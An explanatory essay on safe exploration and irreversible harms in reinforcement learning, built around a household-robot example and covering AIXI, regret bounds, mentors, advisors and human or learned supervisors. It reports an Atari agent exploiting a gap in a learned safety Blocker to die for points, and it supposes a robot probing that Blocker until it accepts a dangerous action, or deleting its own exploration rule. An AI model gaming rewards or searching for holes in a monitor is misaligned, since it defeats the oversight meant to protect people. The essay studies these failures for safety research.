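### A perfect reasoner that never looks

Better reasoning alone doesn't guarantee enough exploration. AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives each a prior probability, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is a useful test case because its mistakes can't come from faulty arithmetic or a missing hypothesis.

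Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI can still keep a bad policy indefinitely if it starts with what they call a dogmatic prior. They construct one as follows:

1. Choose any policy π that a computer could carry out, such as always leaving pans near the edge.
2. Take an ordinary prior over environments, and call its combined predictions ξ.
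3. Define an environment ν that matches ξ exactly while the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to zero and stays there for ever.
4. Build the new prior from ν with weight ½ and ξ with weight ε/2, where ε is a small number.

As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no observation can favour one over the other. The agent's probability for ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Suppose the agent scales its expected future reward to lie between 0 and 1. Departing from π then yields nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most

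ε / (1 + ε) < ε.

With ε = 0.05, the agent is about 95% sure that any departure from π leads to ruin, so it values a departure at no more than 0.048. It will keep following π as long as it expects more than 0.05 from doing so.

Now suppose a cat is burned, and the reward the agent expects from π falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The agent has noticed the harm, counts it as bad and reasons flawlessly, but it still leaves the next pan near the edge. Unlike an agent with a prior of zero, it gives the truth some probability, but it never takes the action that would produce the evidence. Its forecasts won't reveal the problem, because AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly and is wrong only about what would happen if it did something else.

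The theorem requires that a computer can carry out π, that the agent has followed π so far, and that the expected reward from π stays above ε. If that reward falls low enough, the agent has little to lose and stops following π. Leike and Hutter say that the result extends to Bayesian agents generally, provided someone can set the prior weights freely. One exception is a class of environments in which the agent can always get back to any situation. If it also looks further and further ahead, it learns to act optimally there, roughly because it has no permanent ruin to fear.

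No engineer would choose this prior, and Leike and Hutter call it unnatural, but milder versions of the problem occur without it. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) ran approximations of AIXI with uniform priors in small mazes containing sources of reward. The agents largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a larger maze, one agent stayed beside a poor source of reward and never found the better one. Agents explored more when their model didn't specify the maze's layout, because they had more to learn.

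Adding exploration can fix the dogmatic agent. One modified version, BayesExp, explores for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount. Departing from π once and getting an ordinary result would refute ν. BayesExp's average shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks to zero, whatever its prior.

That guarantee only compares the agent with the best it could still do from where it is, so an agent can satisfy it even after falling into a trap, a state from which it can never recover the lost value. Leike and Hutter also point out that BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous. According to a later theorem, sufficiently thorough explorers end up incapacitated in worlds where incapacitation is possible. Another repair, Thompson sampling, picks one hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts on it for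 a while. It has the same kind of guarantee, but in the mazes it usually did worse than the approximation of AIXI, partly because it could plan only a few steps ahead.

### The case against forced exploration

*Musings on Exploration*, an essay on decision theory, argues against exploration steps, which are rules that make an agent sometimes take an action it would otherwise reject. If the world contains traps, an agent that keeps exploring forever will eventually fall into one. Its examples of actions nobody should try just to gain information include launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downwards when close to the ground.

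Even rare random actions add up. Suppose a household robot does 40 chores a day and takes a random action in 1% of them, or 146 times a year. If one in 1,000 of these actions causes a serious injury, the robot has about a 14% chance of causing at least one in a year, and a fleet of 1,000 robots would cause about 146 serious injuries a year.

The essay also predicts that a capable agent would remove such a rule from its own code because it would estimate that the rule makes things worse. One commenter disagrees, arguing that an agent that understood why exploration was useful would keep the rule. Both could be right about different agents, but the dogmatic AIXI, which needs the rule most, would also be the most inclined to delete it.

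According to the essay, an agent should explore only when it believes that the action is not a trap and that what it learns will be worth more than what it loses by trying. In the jar example, suppose that after the first slip, the robot gives a 30% chance to the new grip working 70% of the time and a 70% chance to it working only 10% of the time. Ten more trials would nearly always show which is true. If the grip is bad, the trials cause about four extra failures, or 2.8 when weighted by the 70% chance. If it is good, the robot avoids about 200 failures over the next 1,000 jars, or 60 when weighted by the 30% chance. A robot that planned ahead would therefore go back to the new grip without any rule forcing it to. The same calculation would stop it from testing hot oil around a cat.

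The essay acknowledges that this doesn't help an agent with a dogmatic prior, because such an agent expects every trial to end in ruin. It proposes that the agent should ask a person early on, whenever it suspects a trap, and later look for evidence elsewhere, such as small tests that reveal the danger of a large explosion. A hypothesis that one action is ruinous, with no sign of this anywhere else, needs an extra law of nature for that action alone, so a reasonable prior should give it little weight.

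Another commenter replies that some irreversible choices come without earlier clues. A hypothesis may predict everything correctly until a critical moment and only then predict wrongly. In that case, the agent would have to ask for help at exactly that moment.

### Finding out without trying

Information about most household dangers already exists. A robot doesn't need to burn a cat to learn that hot oil burns, because many people have written about it. It can also make its mistakes in simulation. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that learned from a simulated humanoid's falls where to place its feet when crossing a bar. This fits the theory of Slivkins and colleagues, in which an agent needs fewer trials when one observation also gives it information about other options.

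But knowledge from text can also stop an agent from checking its assumptions. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) asked language models to choose repeatedly among three fields with names like "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". They measured regret from 0 (always choosing the best field) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the names matched the harvests, OLMo-3.1 32B scored 0.01. When the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst fields, it scored 0.97, because it almost always chose the worst field despite the poor harvests. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15 both times, the same as the upper-confidence-bound method. But it was also misled in a similar test about recommending clothes, where its score rose from 0.07 to 0.56.

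Models explored much more when the payoffs were negative numbers, even though the differences between the options were the same. A robot that receives penalties for injuries might be more likely to try something else than one that earns slightly smaller rewards. But this would not help it discover a harmful habit that has not yet led to a penalty.

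## Mistakes that cannot be undone

A robot that kills a cat may notice what it did, find the cause and change its behaviour, but it cannot bring the cat back. If it instead gives up on a good way of opening jars, it can return to that method later, having lost only some jars.

### Regret and traps

Suppose an agent receives a reward r between 0 and 1 at each of T steps. Its regret is

R(T) = max E[r₁ + … + r_T] − E[r₁ + … + r_T],

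where the first term is the expected total for the best possible policy and the second is the expected total for the agent's own. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, call a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees that regret grows more slowly than T. The average loss per step then shrinks towards zero. If regret grows like √T, for example, it is 100 after 10,000 steps, or 1% of the maximum, and 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.1%.

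*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state after which the agent's regret must grow at least in proportion to T. The robot that never went back to the better jar grip also had regret that grew this way, but it could have stopped the loss at any time by trying that grip again, whereas an agent in a trap can do nothing to stop it.

### Two unmarked doors

Suppose a robot stands in front of two identical doors. One leads to a room where it will receive a reward of 1 at every step, and the other to a room where it will always receive 0. It can't leave either room once it enters, and waiting outside earns nothing.

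If the robot opens the left door straight away with probability q, and otherwise the right one, its expected total is qT if the good room is on the left and (1 − q)T if it is on the right. The average of the two is

½ × [qT + (1 − q)T] = T/2,

whatever q is. An agent that knew the right door would get T. The robot's average regret is therefore at least T/2, which is 500 after 1,000 steps and 5,000 after 10,000. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because nothing the robot can observe beforehand depends on which room is good. Its first reward inside tells it the answer, but by then it can't use it.

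*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A safe alternative reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. If waiting outside earned the robot a reward of 0.6 per step, waiting would be better than guessing, but the robot would still get 0.4 less per step than an agent that knew the right door.

If the rooms have exits, however, and the robot needs ten steps to get from the bad room to the good one, it loses only about ten rewards by its mistake, whether it goes on to run for 1,000 steps or a million.

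### What the usual guarantees assume

Most mathematical guarantees for learning agents assume that the agent can never get permanently stuck. In a communicating environment, the agent can get from any state to any other. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) expresses this with the diameter D, which is roughly the time the agent needs to travel by the best route between the two states that are hardest to connect. The environment is communicating if D is finite.

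The diameter also affects how good the guarantee is. According to *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), the regret of a well-known algorithm called UCRL2 eventually grows no faster than a multiple of

Z × S × (D² / Δ) × log T.

Here S is the number of states, Z is the number of state-action pairs, and Δ is the gap in long-run average reward between the best policy and worse ones. Since log T grows far more slowly than T, the agent learns. But if the slowest recovery takes 100 times as long, the bound becomes 10,000 times larger. If the environment contains a trap, D is infinite, so there is no finite bound.

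Other guarantees assume that the world resets after each episode, as it did in most scenes of the LEAF benchmark. Kosoy describes a subtler version, in which nothing resets but researchers measure each episode's regret starting from the state in which earlier episodes left the agent. A robot that had killed the cat would then have zero regret in later episodes if it did as well as possible in a home without a cat. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for sufficiently general guarantees of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter.

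*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a plain-language commentary, explains why researchers make these assumptions. An agent that must eventually find the best option has to try everything many times, so it discovers any trap by falling into it. This does no harm in a simulator, because engineers can restart the program. But Plaut and colleagues point out that a driverless car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

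### Why survival chances multiply

Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance in each round of causing a catastrophe, meaning a harm that nothing can repair. Its chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If each round is a chore and the robot does 40 a day, it reaches 1,000 rounds in 25 days. To have a 99% chance of reaching 1,000, it would need to reduce the risk per chore to about one in 100,000.

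Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build this into the agent's objective. The payoff μ in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The chance of avoiding it altogether is then

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

This follows from the chain rule of probability, so it holds even if the risks in different rounds depend on each other.

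Adding up the payoffs from each round would hide the risk of catastrophe. Suppose one robot is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds, while another is perfectly safe in 999 rounds and certain to cause a catastrophe in the other. Both robots' payoffs add up to 999 out of 1,000, but the first has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the second has no chance.

Averages can mislead in the same way. Suppose a robot becomes safer with experience, so that its risk in round t is 1/t from the second round on. After 1,000 rounds its average risk is about 0.65% and still falling towards zero, which a standard guarantee would count as success. But its chance of having avoided catastrophe is

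½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × 999/1,000 = 1/1,000.

If the risk fell as 1/t² instead, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would never drop below one half. A robot therefore has to improve fast enough to keep its total risk small. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero, and prove that an agent can achieve this under certain conditions if it can ask for help.

The product gives no weight to a second catastrophe, because the chance of having none is zero after the first. This makes sense if the first one ends everything. If the robot could go on to kill someone else, engineers would also want to use a sum to count the expected number of deaths.

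### Why thorough explorers destroy themselves

If traps make low regret impossible to guarantee, researchers can ask for a weaker guarantee like BayesExp's, called asymptotic optimality. It requires only that an agent eventually does as well as it still can from wherever it has ended up. Leike and colleagues warn that this gives the agent no reason to avoid traps.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this weaker goal is dangerous. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer program could describe. By their main theorem, any given event, including the agent's own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible to such an agent. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity with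 even a small fixed chance of causing it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible, because in the real world this would usually mean a huge loss of ability, just as an autopilot that cannot crash its plane has probably lost control of it.

The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal rewards for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption. The proof, in simplified form, goes like this:

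1. Suppose a robot keeps passing an open upstairs window but, after a certain date, never climbs out again.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one until the robot next climbs out, and then gives it the maximum reward for ever. A computer program could describe this world, so the robot must eventually do well there too.
3. While the robot stays indoors, the two worlds look the same, so it behaves the same way in both.
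4. In the second world, it could have the maximum reward for ever each time it passes the window. By the No Heaven assumption, it is getting less than that, and the shortfall never shrinks to zero. So the robot isn't asymptotically optimal after all.
5. An asymptotically optimal robot must therefore climb out again and again. If each climb has a probability of at least ε of destroying it, its chance of surviving n climbs is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero.

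If ε is 1%, the robot has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 climbs. A weaker version of the theorem applies to agents that are optimal only on average over time.

The theorem does not establish when the agent will be destroyed, and it applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable world. A household robot that is sure there is no paradise outside the window has no reason to check. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and that he never tested it but was bothered that he might be missing out. The theorem therefore works better as an argument against wanting this kind of optimality than as a prediction about real robots.

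A Bayesian agent can decide to give up on such questions. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always pays ½. A second action pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent gives a 50% chance that this date never comes. It values each reward 10% less than one a step earlier. On a scale where taking the safe action for ever is worth 0.5, trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the second action will never pay. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so it should stop. It may miss a large reward that begins at step 200, but it has a good reason to accept that. (With a bad enough prior, an agent may stop exploring much too early, as the dogmatic version of AIXI does.)

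### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the agent should leave exploration to a mentor, a person or trusted system that can choose actions for it. Their agent, Mentee, starts with prior beliefs about how the world works and how the mentor behaves. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor take over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs.

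There is a proof that Mentee's probability of handing over control falls to zero and that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Roughly, Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't keep learning a fixed amount from the mentor forever. As it runs out of things to learn, its predictions of what the mentor's policy would achieve become accurate, so it would switch policies if its own were doing worse.

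Mentee also ran in a simulated 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where all the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed over control on about 7% of steps. The test shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task, but a real mentor would not know where every danger is.

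Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Mentee has no overall guarantee of safety. When it isn't exploring, it can still destroy itself by doing what it wrongly believes is best, and the robot that left the pan near the edge wasn't exploring either.

### Can an agent learn about a trap before meeting it?

Kosoy argues that a prior containing traps is in general unlearnable. The argument uses Bayesian regret, which averages an agent's regret over the hypotheses in its prior, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot at the two doors starts out 99% sure that the good room is on the left. Its best policy is to open the left door, which earns 0.99 per step on average, while an agent that knew the answer would earn 1. The average loss is 0.01 per step, however far ahead the robot plans. Better knowledge at the start would reduce this loss, but experience can't, because the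 robot learns which room is good only after choosing.

The robot can still make the best choice its prior allows, but that choice is hard to compute. Kosoy's overview of this research, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), notes that even approximating the best policy is NP-hard when there are traps. This means no known method can do this efficiently in every case, even with only a few hypotheses.

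Some priors with traps are learnable, though. If the doors had keyholes, the robot would lose almost nothing by looking through one first. The overview describes a more general version called the expanding safety envelope. The agent begins with actions it already knows are safe, uses them to discover more safe actions, and continues from there. It may never find the best policy if discovering it requires an action the agent can't confirm is safe.

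Whether an agent in our world can learn enough about an irreversible mistake before making it is disputed. In an online discussion with Kosoy, another researcher imagined an agent that gives a 5% chance to starting a nuclear war being a good thing. If the agent uses Thompson sampling, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and acts as if it were true. Each pick then has a 5% chance of starting the war, and if the agent's beliefs didn't change, the total risk would pass 50% by the 14th pick. Kosoy wanted to describe the kinds of environment in which an agent can reliably learn enough to avoid such mistakes. The other researcher thought this was worth studying but doubted that our world is such an environment. If it isn't, an algorithm that is safe only in those environments wouldn't be safe here.

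The critic also suggested several reasons why people manage to avoid so many traps. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, most effects of an action stay local and fade, and small things often behave like large ones, so people can experiment on a small scale. Kosoy replied that some of these reasons amount to the world being effectively reversible for humanity as a whole, as long as nobody applies too much power to it. A household robot is unlikely to do permanent damage to humanity, but the harm it does may still be permanent for the person or animal that suffers it.

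### Final for the victim or final for the learner

The mathematics is mostly about the agent's own losses. In a home, the one who can't recover is usually somebody else.

| Event | Is it final for the victim? | Is it final for the learner? |
|---|---|---|
| Hot oil burns the cat's leg, which heals | No | No |
| The robot kills the cat | Yes | No |
| The robot falls downstairs and destroys its only records | There is no other victim | Yes for this robot, but the company can learn from the wreck |
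| A disaster kills the people who could correct the robots | Yes | Probably |

A robot that kills someone can usually keep learning as before, because its sensors, memory and software still work and it can send its records to the company. The death may still be a trap in the formal sense. If the robot's objective values every day that the person lives, the death permanently lowers its rewards, but the robot can still learn to protect other people.

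Learning from a harmful mistake can therefore protect later victims in many cases, but not the first. Suppose a behavior kills someone once in 100,000 uses, and a fleet of 1,000 robots uses it a total of 10,000 times a day. On average, someone dies every ten days. If the company then needs eight weeks to install a fix, as Waymo did after the first known school bus incident, six or seven people will have died by then, including the first victim. A complete fix would prevent about 36 deaths a year after that.

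If robots could make 50 unrelated kinds of fatal mistake, and could discover each one only by making it, 50 people would die even if the whole fleet learned perfectly and instantly from each death. Broader lessons would reduce this number. For example, a robot that learned to keep hot things out of reach after scalding a cat might also avoid scalding a toddler.

People's response to a harm can also stop a robot from learning any further. A company may scrap a robot model that has killed someone, or a regulator may ban it. A permanent ban would end both the learning and the danger. California's ban on Waymo's driverless freeway trips was milder, since the company could continue testing with specialists behind the wheel.

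### Are most harms recoverable?

Most robot mistakes, such as dropping a spoon or putting a cup in the wrong cupboard, can be undone. A theory built on eternal paradise and eternal ruin has little to do with these mistakes, and the ordinary guarantees may be a reasonable guide to them. But if a robot makes five mistakes a day and 999 in 1,000 are recoverable, it will still cause nearly two permanent harms a year.

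Even if every mistake can be undone in principle, that may not be enough. A broken hip can take months to heal, and the UCRL2 bound grows with the square of the slowest recovery time. An agent could satisfy such a bound and still do a great deal of damage before it learns.

The reply is more useful when the robot can tell recoverable mistakes from permanent ones in advance. It could then experiment freely with how to stack plates and be very cautious with hot oil. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents trying to arrange a child's surroundings so that a broken arm is possible but a broken neck isn't. But dangerous actions don't always look dangerous. Putting the pan near the edge probably looked as easy to undo to the robot as putting a plate there.

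### How people manage

People live among cliffs, poisons and traffic, and most of them survive long enough to learn a great deal. This is consistent with the theorems, which are about agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable world. People don't meet that standard, because they leave some dangerous actions untried. Nearly everyone avoids jumping off a roof to find out what would happen, for example, and accepts a small chance of missing a large benefit. People do well without this kind of optimality, and a robot could too.

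People start with a lot of help. They evolved some useful fears, and their parents watch them for years while they learn what is dangerous. Much of what they know about poisonous mushrooms comes from others who ate one and died. Humanity could survive learning this way because each mushroom killed only a few people.

A robot whose model was trained on human writing has much of this knowledge, which should help it avoid familiar mistakes, such as leaving a baby alone in a bath. The knowledge helps less with dangers that people have never faced, including those specific to robots, such as a software update that makes every robot in a fleet commit the same mistake.

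## Learning to avoid a harm without causing it first

A robot can avoid its first serious accident only if it learns about the danger another way. It can ask a person, work under someone who stops it in time, make the mistake in a simulator, or learn from accidents that happened to people. The small, reversible tests in LEAF-Lite can also help, but only when the robot already suspects a particular danger.

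### Asking a mentor

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues worked out when asking for help is enough. In each round, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. As before, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in a round. The agent's regret is

(μ₁ × … × μ_T for the mentor) − (μ₁ × … × μ_T for the agent).

If the mentor has a 99% chance of getting through all T rounds safely and the agent has a 96% chance, the regret is three percentage points. The agent never observes μ, because in real life people see whether an accident happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

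An agent that always asks has no regret, but it also saves the mentor no work. The aim is for regret and the rate of asking both to fall towards zero as the number of rounds grows. To achieve this, the agent has to reuse answers, so the theory assumes what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor chose an action in situation x′ and the agent copies it in situation x, the added risk is at most

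L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant.

Even with this assumption, the general problem is hopeless. Suppose every situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and the line has 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one it is says nothing about the other sections. The wrong action is only slightly dangerous, with an average risk of one in 40,000. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It will take the wrong action about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about

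e^(−450,000 / 40,000) ≈ 1 in 77,000,

although the mentor would have been safe every time. Plaut and colleagues proved that this holds generally. In the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

### When the mentor's rule can be learned

The mentor in that example follows a rule with 10,000 unrelated parts. Real mentors often follow simpler rules, such as keeping hot pans at least a certain distance from the edge. Plaut and colleagues show that asking works if the mentor's rule comes from a known family that isn't too varied. One measure of variety is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations that rules in the family can label in every possible way. It is 1 for rules that differ only in the minimum distance. If it is finite, and the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places,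 the following method works:

1. Give every candidate rule a weight, pick one at random in proportion to the weights, and see which action it recommends.
2. Check whether the mentor is known to have chosen that action in a situation within a distance ε of this one. If not, ask, do what the mentor does and store the answer.
3. If so, take the action.
4. Occasionally ask at random anyway, and reduce the weight of each rule that disagrees with the mentor.

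When the agent acts alone, the mentor has taken the same action somewhere nearby, so the added risk is at most L × ε. If the agent departs from the mentor's choice R times, the total added risk is at most L × ε × R. With L = 1, ε = 0.001 and R = 20, this limit is 2%. An agent that expects to work for longer uses a smaller ε, so its total added risk can approach zero even though it acts more often.

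An agent can avoid catastrophe without being useful. In their 2025 follow-up, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in worlds with irreversible mistakes, no resets and an unlimited number of states. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and then follows their own path. If the agent walked into the bad room, every reward it lost afterwards would therefore count against it. They prove that the agent's total shortfall in reward over T rounds is at most T + 1 times its regret for catastrophes, using a version of regret that adds up the risks. If that regret shrinks to zero, so does the average shortfall per round.

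The price is a great many questions. In the 2025 result, the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls roughly as

T^(−1/(2n + 2)),

where n is the number of features that describe a situation.

| Features | Share of a million rounds spent asking | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 18% | 100 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

These figures are upper bounds for an agent that starts with no knowledge, calculated with the unknown constants set to 1. A household robot whose model was trained on text about hot oil should need to ask far less often. Plaut and colleagues expect starting with existing data to improve the bounds considerably, but they say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

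Even if each robot rarely asks questions, a large fleet can produce many. If 1,000 robots each did 40 chores a day and asked a question about 3% of them, they would send 1,200 questions a day. At two minutes each, answering them would take 40 hours, and some answers would have to arrive in time to keep a robot from spilling oil.

### When the robot doesn't know it should ask

The method depends on step 2, where the agent decides whether a situation is familiar. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure distances between situations perfectly, and compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

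The check can fail if the robot's description of a situation leaves out something that affects the risk. Suppose the robot records the counter, the pan and the hob, but not whether a cat lives in the home. Two kitchens that differ only in whether there is a cat are then at distance zero from each other. Local generalization fails here because the risk in the two kitchens is different. If a mentor in the home without a cat leaves the pan near the edge because it's safe there, the robot will do the same in the home with a cat, without asking.

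*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a practical detector for unfamiliar situations. Two neural networks each receive the robot policy's internal summary of what it observes. Engineers give the first network random weights and never change them. They train the second to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. The outputs then match closely in familiar situations and tend to differ in unfamiliar ones. Researchers originally proposed this technique to encourage agents to explore what was new to them, but here the robot uses it as a signal to be careful.

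Such a detector should react to an unfamiliar object on the counter. It probably won't react to a pan near the edge if that was normal in the successful runs, so the robot can miss a danger that looks familiar.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether comparing the likelihood of a change with that of its reverse would help detect unfamiliar conditions. The comparison added no benefit over a simpler signal. The paper also warns that false alarms can teach operators to ignore the alerts.

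Asking a mentor doesn't prevent harm when the mentor is wrong. The guarantees only compare the agent with the mentor, so an agent with no regret can be just as dangerous as the mentor. In Austin, a Waymo car asked a remote assistant about the school bus and drove past it because the assistant answered wrongly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI where no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

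### An advisor who is safe but not skilled

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning lets an agent become better than the person it learns from. The person, here called an advisor, has to be "sane", which means two things. They never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every situation they have at least some minimum chance of taking the best long-term action. They can otherwise be quite bad at the job. The agent works as follows:

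1. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and how the advisor behaves in it.
2. As in Thompson sampling, it picks a hypothesis at random and plans to follow the best policy for it for a while.
3. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still on the list. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take this action here, the agent lets the advisor act instead.
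4. It updates the probabilities after each observation and deletes hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

This solves the problem of the two unmarked doors. A sane advisor never opens the right door if the good room is on the left, or the left door if it is on the right. The robot therefore can't confirm that either door is safe, so it lets the advisor choose. When the advisor opens the left door, the robot learns that the good room is on the left.

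If the agent plans 16 times further ahead, the bound on its average loss per step halves, while the number of delegations only about doubles. But the loss bound nearly triples when the number of hypotheses doubles, and the result covers only finite lists of hypotheses and states.

A single mistake by the advisor can permanently mislead the robot. Suppose the cat's owner, acting as the advisor, absent-mindedly leaves a hot pan near the edge and nothing happens. Every hypothesis in which that spot is a trap implies that a sane advisor would never put a pan there, so the robot rules out all of them and becomes more certain that the spot is safe than the owner was.

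*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier essay on this approach, allows the advisor to make such mistakes, but only if they become rarer as the agent plans further ahead. An owner who leaves a pan within reach at one dinner in 1,000 doesn't meet this condition, because that rate stays the same however far ahead the robot plans. The essay also covers advisors who become unreliable, for example because somebody manipulates them or tampers with their connection to the agent. The proof then requires the advisor to put avoiding such situations ahead of almost everything else, which the essay calls an unrealistically strong assumption.

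No protocol can remove the need for somebody to know which of the two doors is safe. An advisor who has only beliefs about the world can pass them on, and the robot can do as well as those beliefs allow. If the advisor knows no more than the robot, delegating the choice to the advisor doesn't make a mistake less likely.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

A mentor can help only when the agent asks. A supervisor who watches everything doesn't have this problem. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested such a scheme on three Atari video games, with outcomes that they decided to treat as catastrophes:

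1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The Blocker took over from the person, at normal speed, and never stopped supervising.

The catastrophes were moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. The agents learned both games without causing either. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

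In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame without supervision to 0.0001. This is a 50-fold improvement, but still about 100 deaths per million frames. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the easy first level. With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were rare for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably contained nothing similar, and the death rate rose almost to the unsupervised level.

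So the Blocker failed on a new kind of danger, which the agent had found while searching for points. An agent that doesn't benefit from harm would be less likely to find such gaps in the Blocker. But a household robot that scores well for serving dinner quickly might keep proposing slightly different places to leave the pan until the Blocker accepted one.

Human labeling mistakes also affected the death rate. The researchers checked the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker. The death rate then fell from 0.002 to 0.0001.

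Penalties alone worked less well than the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues compared it with agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but could still cause them. Those agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the network kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of trying the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%. This is a problem for the hopeful view, since the agent had learned to avoid the harm but periodically had to relearn it.

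The main cost is human time, which the researchers estimate as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Training a Blocker from such an agent would have taken 110 days. A safer agent therefore takes longer to supervise, because the person has to watch more harmless behaviour to collect enough examples. Suppose a household robot proposes something dangerous in one chore in 500, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each chore. Collecting 120 examples of a single, simple kind of danger would take 500 hours.

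The games also had catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Nobody could have prevented the cat's burn once the cat had jumped, so the supervisor would have had to object when the robot put the pan down. Many people wouldn't have noticed anything wrong at that point.

### Searching for accidents before they happen

Instead of waiting for the agent to attempt something dangerous, engineers can look for situations in which it would. In theory, all they need is a judge who can examine a record of what the agent saw and did, including an imaginary one, and decide whether its behaviour was catastrophic. They then repeat three steps:

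1. Search all possible situations for one in which the agent would act catastrophically.
2. If there is one, add it to the training data as a severe failure, retrain the agent and search again.
3. Let the agent act in the real world only when the search finds nothing.

The search eventually ends if the agent learns competently and a policy exists that is safe in every plausible situation, because the agent learns something from each catastrophe and needs only a limited number of lessons. But checking every plausible situation is impractical, since even a kitchen described by only 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion versions. A practical alternative is to train a second AI, an adversary, to invent situations that make the first one fail. If the adversary finds none, however, it may just not be very good at finding them.

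Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried a search of this kind on robots in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They adapted a video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after each planned movement. They used one language model to propose scenes containing a hazard and another to check that the danger depended on both the picture and the instruction. Image-editing software then added the hazards to pictures of real scenes. The robot's policy acted only inside the generated video, so nobody could get hurt.

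In the simulator, the robot touched a person's hand with its gripper when told to grab a red block quickly. When told to close a laptop, it did so even though a pair of scissors was lying on it. The researchers rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the robot made the same mistakes. They also compared the simulator with more than 1,600 real trials, although these measured success at ordinary tasks rather than safety. The simulator ranked eight versions of the policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

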